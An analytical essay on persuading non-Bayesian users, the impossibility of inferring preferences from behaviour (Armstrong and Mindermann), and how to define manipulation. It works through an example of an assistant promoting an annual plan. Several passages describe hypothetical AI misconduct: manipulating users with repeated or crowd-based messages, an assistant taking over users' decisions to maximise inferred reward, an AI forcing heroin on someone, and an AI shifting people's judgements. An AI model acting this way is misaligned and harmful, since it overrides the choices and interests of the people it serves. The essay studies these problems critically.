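Suppose we accept the linear model and call α the bias. We can't observe a user's belief directly, but we can infer something about it from her choices. Chen and colleagues give the example of a bag with two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time. You draw one, flip it and get heads, so the chance that it's the fair coin falls from 50% to 36%. Someone then offers you another flip of the same coin for $1, paying $1.40 on heads. A Bayesian accepts, expecting to make 6 cents. If someone who isn't worried about risk declines, she must still think the chance that the coin is fair is at least 46%, which means her α is at most a quarter.

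The general method is to find a message that would leave someone with a particular α exactly indifferent between two options, then see which one the person chooses. In the example from Pan and colleagues, a message that justifies a belief of 75% tests whether α is above or below 0.7. If the user buys, α is at least 0.7; otherwise, it is at most 0.7. Because the tester has to follow an honest rule, this message comes up only a third of the time, so the test takes three rounds on average. Chen and colleagues prove that adapting the rule between rounds wouldn't make the test any faster.

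Sometimes one message is enough to test a user's bias. If a user on the monthly plan can either cancel or switch to the annual plan, good news about the service could bring her to the point of switching and bad news to the point of cancelling, so either message would be informative. In other cases no test works. Users with an α of 0.2 and users with an α of 0.4 would both refuse the annual plan whatever the evidence, so offering it can't tell them apart.

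Pan and colleagues show how a company can learn α while selling subscriptions, so it doesn't have to run separate tests. They measure the company's regret, meaning the sales it loses compared with a company that knew α from the start. Suppose the true α is 0.7. If the company guesses 0.6, its message is stronger than necessary and it makes 30 sales per 100 users instead of 33. If it guesses 0.8, the message is too weak and the company makes no sales. It should therefore start with a low guess and raise it in small steps until a user refuses, then go back to the last guess that worked and continue in much smaller steps.

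Over T rounds, the company's total regret grows only in proportion to log log T, and Pan and colleagues prove that no method can achieve slower growth. Ordinary binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values, guarantees only that regret grows no faster than log T. Increasing T from a thousand to a million doubles log T but adds only 1 to log log T (using base-2 logarithms). The company doesn't need to know whether α measures bias or distrust, because the best message is the same either way.

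Both papers assume that the learner already knows the user's prior and what each option is worth to her. They also assume that α never changes and that her prior matches how often the plan suits people. Chen and colleagues say, however, that their results still hold for a wrong prior if the tester knows what it is. They conjecture that testing for bias becomes impossible if people's priors and preferences are private, because different kinds of people might respond to the same message in opposite ways.

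Pan and colleagues also consider a persuader who knows neither the prior nor α. With two options and two possible states of the world, the company can send its message to everyone the plan suits and to a fraction of everyone else, raising that fraction until users stop buying. This still keeps its regret down to log log T. In the running example, users stop buying when the fraction passes one in nine. A perfect Bayesian who started with only a one-in-seven belief that the plan suited them would stop at the same point, since odds of 1 to 6 multiplied by a likelihood ratio of 9 give 3 to 2, or 60%. So the company can find the best message without learning whether its users are biased.

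Users' priors need not match the facts, so the company can't rely on counting how many people the plan suits to work them out. With more options or more states of the world, each choice depends on α and on every part of the prior at once. In some of these cases, regret must grow at least as fast as log T, and Pan and colleagues leave open whether any method can achieve that rate.

### Saying it twice

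A Bayesian reaches the same belief whether she gets her information all at once or in pieces. Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that this isn't true of people who under-react, and that persuaders can take advantage of it. For example, a user with a prior of 25% and an α of 0.4 who sees proof that the plan suits her moves to 55% and doesn't buy. If the assistant shows her the proof again, she treats 55% as her new prior, moves to 73%, and buys. Repetition helps her in this case because the plan does suit her.

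A second round of messages can also undo some of the protection that under-reaction gave. In the example with α at 0.7, a user who doesn't get the first message should be certain that the plan doesn't suit her, but she remains 7.5% confident that it does. The company can then set a stricter rule for the users who didn't get the first message. It promises to message everyone in this group whom the plan suits (there are none) and fewer than one in fifty of the others. Those who get the message buy, which adds roughly one sale per 100 users, always to someone the plan doesn't suit.

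Azrieli and Das prove that if a persuader cares only about which of two options an under-reacting person picks, a sequence of messages always works better than a single one, as long as there is anything to persuade her of. The persuader's power is still limited, however long the sequence, whereas earlier work found that a persuader can lead people with correlation neglect to any belief.

Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, identifies which biases make timing matter. Within a broad class of updating rules, a persuader never gains or loses by splitting up the information if and only if the rule is divisible, meaning that a person reaches the same belief whether she processes several messages together or one by one. Grether's rule is divisible when c is 1, however badly she weighs the evidence, but not when she neglects base rates. With c at 0.5, a company could first send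 a message with no information, which would move a user's belief from 25% to 37%, so the real message wouldn't need to move it as far.

Repetition can also separate bias from distrust, but only if the tester knows how the user thinks the assistant looks up its files. Suppose a user has a prior of 25% that the plan suits her and thinks there is a 60% chance that the assistant opened the wrong file. If the assistant reads out proof that the plan suits her, she goes to 55%, as would a biased user with an α of 0.4. If it then reads the same thing from the same file, she learns nothing new and stays at 55%, whereas the biased user goes to 73%. But if she thinks the assistant looks up her file afresh each time, the repetition is good evidence that it has the right one, and she goes to 82%.

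## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationality

The tests for bias described so far all required knowing something besides the user's behaviour. To measure α, the company had to know what each plan was worth to the user. To tell bias from distrust by repeating a message, it had to know how she thought the assistant looked up its files. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer who knows only the behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

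The person faces a series of situations and takes one of a finite number of actions in each, and the scores in her reward function lie between −1 and 1. Their observer otherwise knows how each action affects what happens next and knows the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. No real company knows this much about anyone, but the assumption makes the result stronger, because an observer who can already predict everything a person would do has nothing left to learn by watching her.

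In this set-up a policy assigns one action to each situation, not a probability, so the example can use a single user who is persuaded by the annual-plan message. She takes the monthly plan if the assistant says nothing about other customers and the annual plan if it does. The observer here knows what she would do in both cases, which an experiment couldn't show for one person at one moment because she either sees the message or doesn't.

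### Any reward function will fit

Armstrong and Mindermann prove (Theorem 1) that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. Their proof uses the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

The user may want to save money, to waste it, or to own whichever subscription has the longer name. For each of these goals, some planner would have her choose the monthly plan without the message and the annual plan with it. The planner in the proof is implausible, but nothing the user does will ever contradict it. Her behaviour does rule out a few planners, such as one that always picks the monthly plan. But any planner that can produce her policy can be paired with a reward function that explains her behaviour.

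Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is. It also has a statistical form. To work out how well a reward function explains some behaviour, one has to average over the planners the person might have:

P(π given R) = Σ P(π given R and p) × P(p)

The last term is how likely each planner was before anyone observed the behaviour. The sum can't be calculated without this probability, which can't be worked out from the behaviour itself.

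Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew that a person's behaviour leaves some doubt about her rewards, even when they know exactly how she makes decisions. Rescaling all her rewards can leave her behaviour unchanged, and so can adding a bonus for arriving in some situation and taking the same amount back (adjusted for the delay) when she leaves it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that, for a noisily rational person with a known β, no amount of data can reveal such bonuses. They are fairly harmless, because the same behaviour is best with or without them as long as the environment stays the same. If the person is fully rational, watching her in enough different environments can remove much of the doubt.

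Doubt about her rationality is a worse problem, because a planner can be irrational in every environment. AI researcher Rohin Shah said on the podcast AXRP (2020) that a list of what to do in each environment is technically a single planner. Shah and colleagues had trained a neural network to infer both a planner and a reward function from the behaviour of simulated people. With no further assumptions, the network found pairs that reproduced the behaviour, but acting on the inferred rewards earned an average true reward of about zero, no better than acting on a random guess.

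### The cost of guessing wrong

An AI that acts on a person's behalf might still hope to limit the damage, by choosing something tolerable whatever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 to show how little this can achieve. For any policy π that the AI follows,

max over R of regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of regret(π′, R)

Under some reward function, the AI's regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

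When an AI picks one of two subscription plans for a user, its worst possible regret is 2, from picking a plan worth −1 to her when the other is worth 1. Always picking the annual plan risks the full 2, while tossing a coin limits expected regret to 1, and no other rule guarantees less. More generally, a policy's regret under a reward function R and its regret under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R, so at least one of the two is half the gap or more. Since the user's behaviour rules out neither R nor −R, observing her doesn't let the AI guarantee lower regret.

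### Three degenerate decompositions

Some of the decompositions that fit a policy are degenerate, in the sense that one half does all the work and the other half is trivial. Armstrong and Mindermann build three of them, and any policy will do as the raw material. This is how they look for the user who switches to the annual plan:

| Planner | Scores without the message (monthly, annual) | Scores with the message (monthly, annual) | How she chooses |
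|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | By a fixed rule that ignores the scores |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest score |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest score |

If we model the user as an indifferent planner, she wants nothing, and her switch from the monthly plan to the annual plan is just an automatic response. Her regret is always zero, but only because no choice could have been better or worse for her, so it makes little sense to call her rational or irrational.

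With the greedy planner, she is perfectly rational, and her regret is also zero. Her reward function gives a point for whatever she does in each situation, so she wants the monthly plan until she hears about the other customers, and then wants the annual plan.

With the anti-greedy planner, she dislikes the monthly plan when the assistant is silent and the annual plan when it shows her the message. She picks the plan she dislikes in both cases and loses a point each time.

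These decompositions are implausible for a real customer, but a similar trick works on a plausible one. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. If p and R reproduce a policy, then so do −p and −R, because the two minus signs cancel. Suppose the sensible account of the user is that she wants to save money and is fairly good at it, apart from a weakness for following the crowd into an annual plan she doesn't need. On the reversed account, she wants to waste money and is fairly bad at it, and following the crowd into the annual plan is one of the few ways she succeeds.

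### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Stuart Armstrong writes in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* that he initially thought it might help here. The razor gets around similar impossibility results elsewhere in machine learning, and one might expect it to rule out implausible planners.

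The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. This length depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible decomposition and every other decomposition takes millions of symbols. The argument therefore needs a condition that excludes rigged languages.

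Under Armstrong and Mindermann's condition, a language is c-reasonable if certain conversions between decompositions never add more than c bits to the length of the shortest program. Some of these conversions work out the policy that any given planner and reward function produce, then express it as one of the three degenerate decompositions. Another puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. Ordinary languages should have a small c because the conversions are easy to write. For instance, picking the highest-scoring action takes a loop and a comparison.

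According to their Proposition 7, all three degenerate decompositions are within c bits of the simplest decomposition that fits the user. The proof starts with the shortest program that produces any fitting decomposition. A longer program can run that one, give one point to the action that comes out and none to the others, and attach the greedy planner. This produces the decomposition in which she is perfectly rational, and adds at most c bits. If the shortest program is a million bits long and c is 100, no degenerate decomposition needs more than 1,000,100 bits.

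Proposition 8 covers the reversed account. Reversing a decomposition adds at most c bits of complexity, and reversing it again restores the original, so their complexities differ by at most c bits. Simplicity therefore gives little basis for deciding whether a person wants to save money or waste it.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that add a penalty for running time, but these may not rule out the degenerate decompositions. The indifferent planner incurs little extra penalty because it takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy planner can take much longer because it works out what the user would do once for each option it compares. With a thousand subscriptions on offer, it repeats the same calculation a thousand times. It and the third planner can avoid the penalty if planners can read the reward function's code. They can then detect that the code only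 checks whether an action matches a certain policy, and run that policy once.

They also reject some simpler repairs. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the indifferent planner, whose reward function is zero everywhere, and penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would still allow a user who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half, which is no more believable. In a note introducing a version of the argument by Armstrong, Shah cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every method that machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models. Shah thinks those methods would probably fail too.

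### What remains a conjecture

An explanation within c bits of the simplest can still carry far less weight than the simplest. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, so even 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million. If the sensible decomposition were the shortest, a strict application of Occam's razor would pick it, even though the degenerate ones would be only slightly longer.

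Armstrong and Mindermann think this is unlikely but don't prove it. Their Conjecture 9 is that any reasonable decomposition, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, has complexity well above the minimum. They offer three arguments for it.

First, a reasonable decomposition must specify how strong each bias is in every situation. In an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence people's judgements, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of the person would have to include that difference. In the annual-plan example, it would have to include how much the crowd's influence weakens as the price rises. The degenerate decompositions contain no such detail, since the user's regret is the same in every situation.

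The first argument shows that the reasonable decomposition is complicated, but the person's policy is complicated too, and the degenerate decompositions contain all of it. The second argument is more relevant. People's judgements about rationality depend on things that the behaviour being judged doesn't reveal, so a reasonable decomposition must contain information beyond that behaviour. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

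Still, brains may contain something like wants and an imperfect way of pursuing them. If so, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might include the reasonable decomposition, and the degenerate ones would be made by adding code to it. The third argument, that thinkers have tried and failed for thousands of years to find a simple way to read off people's preferences, counts against this to some extent, though Armstrong and Mindermann say it is not a proof.

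The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2018 and published its referees' reports on an earlier version, which had a formal theorem at this point in the argument. One referee objected that the theorem depended on a strong assumption that the paper didn't justify, and on a constant, c, that might be very large. The authors' reply persuaded this referee about the assumption. The published version still gives no upper bound on c, and counts a language as reasonable if its c seems "intuitively low enough". The same referee thought the result about regret added little to what Everitt and colleagues had proved, and considered the argument about simplicity the real contribution. Another referee complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour but included no experiment with humans.

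None of this affects Theorem 1. If the conjecture is false, Occam's razor might be enough to find the right decomposition, but it would still be an assumption added to the behavioural data.

### People read each other all the time

People often agree about what others want, even though behaviour alone reveals so little about it. Nearly everyone can tell that a friend is angry, or that being drunk is making him less rational. Armstrong describes inferring preferences from behaviour as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he attributes the agreement to the very similar assumptions people bring to the task.

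In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation other people choose for some purpose, rather than a fact about her like her height. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we predict people, and some machines, by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. Armstrong thinks humans evolved to make this interpretation automatically and in much the same way as each other, which is why it feels like observation. He argues that an AI without the same instincts could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude, without being wrong, that humans are fully rational.

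The theorem concerns what an observer can infer from a policy, and it requires accepting only that people rely on shared assumptions when they infer what others want. Someone who accepts this can still believe that there is a fact of the matter about what people want, because the theorem does not address whether preferences exist in some other form, for instance in the brain.

### Alice's poker hand

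Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this possibility with a poker game between Alice and Bob. The five shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, and Alice holds two more kings, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can fold or call, and she calls.

She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob's affection and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. She would then be calling because she has judged from his confidence that he has the tens, and she expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and she is rational under both.

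Watching Alice in other situations, such as after she glimpses Bob's cards or when she talks to her closest friends, reveals what she wants only if we also make assumptions about humans. The theorem allows an Alice who wants Bob and yet behaves in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. Armstrong agrees that the extra observations would settle the matter for a human Alice. But they do so only because we assume that no human is like the Alice the theorem allows, and we did not learn that from watching her.

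Looking at how Alice reaches her decision is more promising. Suppose there are two versions of Alice, each a short computer program. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both call in this hand, but anyone who reads the code can see which version is trying to win the money. The theorem does not apply here because it assumes that the observer sees only the policy.

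Inspecting a program's code can reveal its preferences because the programmer gave the variables helpful names. If the variable called "chance of winning" actually held the chance of losing, we would draw the opposite conclusion. Brain activity has no such labels, so somebody has to decide which activity represents an estimate and which represents a preference. Even a full description of the mechanism may not be enough. Armstrong gives the example of a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The machine's complete program fits three interpretations: it prefers the first button and the switch overrides that preference, it prefers the second and the switch allows it to act on that preference, or the switch changes its preference.

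Armstrong proposes identifying when a person imagines a situation and labels an action or outcome in it as better or worse, then constructing her preferences from those labels. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objected that identifying the labels would itself require assumptions. When you imagine what a friend would like, for example, your brain contains her labels as well as yours, and an observer has to tell them apart. Armstrong maintained that the labels can be identified and that neuroscientists already know something about them. Despite their doubts, the commenter said they were more optimistic about his proposal than about any other approach to learning people's values.

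With the annual-plan message, a good enough brain scan might show that one user revises her estimate of how often she will use the service, while another clicks the button in response to the word "most", without revising hers. Their policies could be identical, so behaviour alone would not reveal this difference. Even with the scan, someone would still have to judge whether the second user's way of deciding was a mistake.

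### Other starting points

Planners could be judged on performance as well as simplicity. A commenter on *Reward learning summary* suggested scoring each planner by the average reward it would earn if given a randomly chosen reward function. The commenter reasoned that planners with higher scores are more likely to exist, since evolution would favour them.

This proposal would deal with two of the three degenerate decompositions. The indifferent planner acts the same way whatever the reward function, so its average score is mediocre, and the anti-greedy planner's is very low. But a planner that always makes the best choice scores highest, and for a single choice between two plans, that is the greedy planner. So the proposal would favour the decomposition in which the user is perfectly rational and wants whatever she chooses, unless something else counted against her peculiar reward function.

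Others have suggested using obvious examples. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one reader suggested that his using a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself was enough to reject any account on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that it is easy to exclude particular reward functions this way, but that a great many unreasonable ones would remain, and that excluding them all would amount to writing down the right one by hand. The example also relies on the very safe assumption that people don't want to be stabbed, which the observation itself doesn't prove.

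Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this problem with physics, where absurd theories can also fit every observation. In one such theory, tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could favour either theory, but an engineer could use either one, because their predictions are the same. Two decompositions of a person also make the same predictions, but an AI that tries to give her what she wants will act very differently depending on which it uses. A commenter illustrates this with coffee and heroin. On one account, people who drink coffee every morning would rather not, and do it only because of some weakness. On another, people who have never tried heroin are missing something they want. An AI trying to help might take away the coffee if it used the first account, or supply heroin if it used the second.

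### Regret, emotions and stories

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any human or machine that infers preferences from behaviour must be using normative assumptions. They hope that a few weak assumptions, combined with data, would be enough. They don't specify which ones, but Armstrong has since tried to identify some.

The most obvious candidate is everyday regret. If a user says six months later that she should never have bought the annual plan, we can assume that she means it and that buying the plan was a mistake. If she adds that she knew at the time it was a bad idea, that suggests her planner was at fault and not just her luck. But people mislead others, and themselves, about such things. One could train an AI to discount unreliable statements, but as Armstrong points out in *Normative assumptions*, the training data would consist of other people's opinions about which statements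 are unreliable.

Armstrong then asks why everyone agrees that anchoring is a bias, and compares three versions of the experiment. In the first, people offer more for a product after hearing an unrelated high number. In the second, they offer more if the seller has complimented them and less if the seller has insulted them. The third is the same as the second, except that everything will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the first a bias and the third perfectly rational, with the second somewhere in between. Yet in each case something other than the product changes how much people offer. He thinks we judge the cases differently because, in our stories about ourselves, we count pride and reputation as real motives but not random numbers.

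On this view, a theory of rationality is mostly a theory of what shouldn't matter. The disagreement about the annual-plan message is then about whether other customers' choices should matter to the user. If they are like the random number, she is biased when she responds to them. She isn't biased if she cares about fitting in, which makes their choices like a public compliment, or if she learns something from them, as she would from a product review. One commenter added that if somebody really enjoyed anchoring on numbers, paying extra for it would be like buying any other pleasure. We call anchoring a bias because we don't think people care about that sort of thing.

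In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong sorts candidate normative assumptions by their source of evidence: the person's internal models, her regret and surprise, and statements she makes when she is likely to be truthful. Only the internal models provide evidence beyond behaviour. An observer who knows the user's policy already knows what she will say she regrets, and the normative assumption is that those words deserve more weight than her click on the annual plan. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah similarly suggests assuming that what people say about their values and what they do should mostly agree, and adding rules for the cases where they don't.

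Armstrong admits that his list is vague and that different people and cultures would fill it in differently. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to find the one true account of what somebody wants, but less so if the aim is to state the assumptions behind a judgement so that others can dispute them.

### What a definition of manipulation has to add

Defining manipulation as exploiting irrationality therefore requires a normative assumption, which a company can't avoid by collecting more data about its customers. This applies to Armstrong and Mindermann's own definition of overriding someone's preferences, since it measures regret by that person's reward function. A good fit to the data is also a poor defence, because a company can always find a decomposition that predicts its customers' behaviour perfectly and makes them all perfectly rational.

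The same problem arises in less contentious settings. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences from their routes, warns that two methods can produce the same policy even though the rewards and constraints mean different things in each. If the data omit something that affected the traveller's choice, such as her beliefs about traffic, the method may wrongly attribute its effect to her preferences.

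The theorem shows that all the decompositions fit the behaviour equally well, but they can still differ in how good they are. We have excellent reasons to think that customers don't hate everything they buy, even though those reasons don't come from the purchase records. A company can also still measure or predict its message's effect.

If we assume only that each plan's worth to the user doesn't depend on whether the message is on her screen, we can rule out both the greedy and the anti-greedy decompositions, because their scores change when the message appears. The assumption also means that one of her two choices is a mistake by her own reward function, unless the two plans are worth exactly the same to her. Either the message led her to choose the worse plan, or she would have chosen the worse plan without it. Telling which requires a further assumption about what she wants.

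## One behaviour, three verdicts on manipulation

An AI system that shows people manipulative adverts and then watches them buy may conclude that they really like the products. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, use planners and reward functions to describe what has gone wrong, which they call overriding a person's reward function. The term covers everything from manipulative adverts, at the mild end, to drug injections and forced brain surgery.

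A person's policy already covers situations in which somebody has manipulated or coerced her, so an AI can override her without changing either her planner or her reward function. It does this by putting her in a situation where her planner serves her badly.

### The set-up and the formula

Armstrong and Mindermann imagine two copies of a person's world that differ only in how she behaves. In the first she follows her usual policy, and in the second she perfectly pursues a goal that the AI picked for her. The AI chooses once, at the start, which copy she will be in. In the annual-plan example, the user again takes the monthly plan if the assistant keeps quiet and the annual plan if it shows the message.

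Let V(a, R) be the score she can expect, by reward function R, from what she actually does after the AI takes action a. The regret of that action is

regret(a, R) = max over b of V(b, R) − V(a, R)

where b ranges over everything the AI could have done. The AI overrides her reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret by that function. Armstrong and Mindermann don't set a threshold for "high".

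Suppose that when the assistant says nothing, the monthly plan is worth 1 to the user and the annual plan 0.2. Armstrong and Mindermann allow two planners. One is rational in every situation. The other is rational until the message appears, but then picks the annual plan regardless of what she wants. They also allow two reward functions. One scores the plans the same way with or without the message. The other, which they call "twisted", changes when the message appears, and in this example it swaps the two scores.

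If she planned rationally and her wants had not changed, she would stay on the monthly plan. Her behaviour therefore rules out that pair but is consistent with the other three.

| Reading | How she responds to the message | What she wants after seeing it | Value of her choice without the message | Value with it | Regret of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Rationally | The annual plan | 1 | 1 | 0 |
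| Two | Automatically | The annual plan | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three | Automatically | The monthly plan | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On the first reading, the message changed what she wants, and she acted sensibly on her new preference. On the second, the message made her pick the plan regardless of what she wanted, but also happened to make her like it. On the third, she would still rather pay monthly, and the assistant has overridden her reward function. All three readings predict the same choices, so the verdict on manipulation depends entirely on which reading is used.

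The second reading relies on a coincidence, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, but it reveals a gap in the definition. Regret depends only on where she ends up, not on how she got there. Regret would also be zero in Renzo's case from the first section, in which someone does what she has reason to do but for the wrong reason.

A wider choice of planners would allow more readings. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* compares the switch on its button-pressing machine to forced brain surgery under one interpretation and to release from "annoying social obligations" under another. Similarly, the user might have wanted the annual plan all along but avoided it out of a groundless fear of long contracts until the message reassured her. Sending the message would then have a regret of 0 and staying silent would have a regret of 0.8, so the assistant would override her reward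 function by saying nothing.

### Compared with what?

Armstrong gives a different formula for the same idea in a forum post, *Rationality and overriding human preferences*:

regret = V*(a, R) − V(a, R)

Here V* is the best she could have done after the AI took action a. The paper's formula compares the AI's action with the AI's other options, while the post's formula compares the person's choices with her best choices.

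On the third reading, both formulas give the message a regret of 0.8. They disagree if the company withdraws the monthly plan instead. The user then takes the annual plan, because it is the only one left, and is 0.8 worse off. The paper's formula gives a regret of 0.8, but the post's gives 0, because she did the best she could. The post's answer seems better if the question is whether the company exploited a weakness in her reasoning. (This case can't arise in the paper's own set-up, where the AI's action affects only how she behaves.)

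Under both formulas, an assistant can override its users' wants by saying nothing. Suppose 100 users would all be better off paying monthly. Without the message, 27 take the annual plan anyway and lose 0.8 each, a total of 21.6. With the message, 73 take it and lose a total of 58.4. By the post's formula, saying nothing overrides the users' wants more than a third as much as showing the message does. The paper's formula gives the same figures if the assistant could have made everyone choose perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that an AI has overridden a person's reward function if it doesn't help her become perfectly rational.

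Armstrong defends it in the post by arguing that an AI that knew what we wanted but did nothing while we failed to get it would be failing in its role. That may be so, but a waiter who lets you order a dish you won't enjoy hasn't manipulated you. Definitions that use the AI's inaction as the baseline avoid this problem, though they have others.

As an alternative test, the post suggests checking whether the person's behaviour still depends on what she wants. An incompetent person would act differently if she wanted different things, even if she was never very efficient at getting them, whereas an overridden person would do the same thing whatever she wanted. By this test, silence needn't count as overriding, since the 27 users who choose badly without the message may only be careless. The test also detects overriding in the second reading, where the message produces an automatic response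 but no regret.

However, nobody can give a user different wants and see what she does. The company could raise the price of the annual plan and check whether the message still worked. That would be a reasonable substitute if we already assume that users care about price. Without such an assumption, a message that still works at the higher price might only mean that she doesn't mind paying more.

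### An assistant that takes over

The missing default matters more if an AI's job is to maximise the reward it has inferred. Left alone, the 100 users get a total value of 78.4 from their choices, but they would get 100 if the assistant could decide for them. An assistant that maximised only this total would therefore take over. Smitha Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot serving people's preferences shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person, and Armstrong and Mindermann call the takeover "the darker side of that argument". By their definition, the takeover doesn't count as overriding, because its regret is zero.

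They concede in a footnote that their formalism doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". One possible repair is to add the value of choosing for oneself to the reward function. In this example, the assistant would then leave users alone if each valued making her own choice at more than 0.216. But the modeller would have to supply that value, and the users' choices between the two plans don't reveal it.

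Even a perfectly rational person may not be safe from such an AI. Suppose the monthly plan is worth 0.5 to her and a quarterly plan 0.499, and a message would make her pick the quarterly plan. The AI assigns a 99% chance that the message wouldn't change what she wants and a 1% chance that it would make the quarterly plan worth 1 to her. Saying nothing has an expected value of 0.5. Sending the message has an expected value of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.499, or about 0.504, so the AI sends it. By its own estimate, the message will almost certainly leave her slightly worse off, but the small chance of a large gain outweighs that. The AI can also choose which new want to aim for, so it can look for one that is easy to satisfy and leaves her only slightly worse off by her present standards.

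### Heroin and socks

An AI can come to misread people's behaviour by learning more about them. In Armstrong's *Heroin model*, an AI can either force heroin on someone or leave her alone. She will desperately seek out more if it does, but will make a moderate effort to avoid the drug if left alone.

The AI starts out more than 90% sure that she dislikes heroin. On a scale from −2 to 2, it expects forcing the drug on her to be worth less than −1.15 and leaving her alone to be worth more than 1.15, so it leaves her alone. Suppose it then learns exactly how she would behave in each case. Because it assumes people are rational, the only reward function it considers that still fits is one in which she strongly wants heroin if someone has forced it on her and mildly wants to avoid it otherwise. By that function, forcing heroin on her is worth 2 and leaving her alone is worth 1, so the AI forces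 it on her.

Better predictions have made the AI behave worse. Watching her for longer won't correct the mistake, for the reasons given in the previous section. If the AI had instead assumed that forced heroin makes people crave more heroin regardless of what they wanted before, her craving would not have been evidence of what she wanted.

In the discussion of the model, Armstrong suggests replacing the heroin with a single sock, so that the AI gives someone one sock and she goes looking for another. This can be formally the same case, because what she seeks still depends on what the AI did. But the first reading is plainly right here, since a person with one sock has a good reason to want a second, and nobody would say that the gift had overridden her reward function. Only a prior belief about what is irrational separates the sock from the heroin. The annual-plan message is harder to classify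 because people don't share as firm a belief about whether following the crowd is irrational.

One reader objected that the heroin user needn't be irrational, and imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms. A rational person would avoid this drug, but would keep taking it once someone had forced it on her. The post's formula gives a regret of zero, since the victim is making the best of her situation. The paper's formula does better because it compares her situation with the one she would have been in without the drug.

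Another commenter pointed out that the person never chooses whether the AI will force heroin on her, so her behaviour can't show how the rewards with and without the injection compare. If we subtract 1,000 points from everything that happens after the injection, the reward function still predicts the same behaviour, but now the AI should leave her alone. The commenter also asked why her craving should show that having heroin is rewarding rather than that going without it is unpleasant. Armstrong agreed that the AI would need a way to put different reward functions on a common scale. He had been thinking of an AI that estimates the size of a reward from how hard the person works for it.

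This objection also affects the annual-plan example. On the first reading, the message has a regret of 0 only because we set the annual plan's score after the message equal to the monthly plan's score before it. If the scores after the message were 0.5 for annual and −0.3 for monthly, the user would behave the same way, but the paper's formula would give the message a regret of 0.5. The post's formula would still give 0, because it compares only the choices open to her after the message.

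### Where people agree

The best reply to these difficulties is that people don't find all the readings equally believable. Armstrong and Mindermann say that any reasonable prior would give the twisted reward function a very low probability. Nearly everyone would agree that forced heroin overrides a person's wants and that the gift of a sock doesn't. Armstrong grants in *Humans interpreting humans* that some of the preferences his formal models allow make no sense as human preferences. An AI that shared these judgements could apply the override definition correctly in the extreme cases.

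The judgements help less with the annual-plan message. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions and tend to overlook their own biases. If the company asked the user whether the message overrode her wants, her answer might therefore depend on how it asked.

Armstrong makes a related point in *The limits of corrigibility*, where he asks what it would take for an AI to be helpful while keeping its user in control. He thinks an AI could plausibly learn from examples to avoid obvious forms of manipulation, such as tricks, threats and emotional abuse. But avoiding them would achieve little if the AI could get the same result through an hour of gentle, enjoyable conversation.

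One of Armstrong's examples is a billionaire who wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks his valet to teach him. The valet could emphasise administrative costs, animals or health. Each would fit the billionaire's present ideas, but each would lead him to want something different. The regret formula requires a reward function, and the billionaire doesn't have a settled one yet. Armstrong concludes that an AI can't rule out subtle manipulation without doing most of the work of establishing what people truly value.

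Shared judgement could also change under the AI's influence. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), considers training an AI to copy people's overall sense of which kinds of influence are good and bad. He worries that an AI with its own goals could gradually shift that sense. If assistants spend years telling millions of customers what similar customers choose, following the crowd may come to seem sensible, and most people would then accept the reading on which the message has no regret.

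## What experiments and added assumptions can identify

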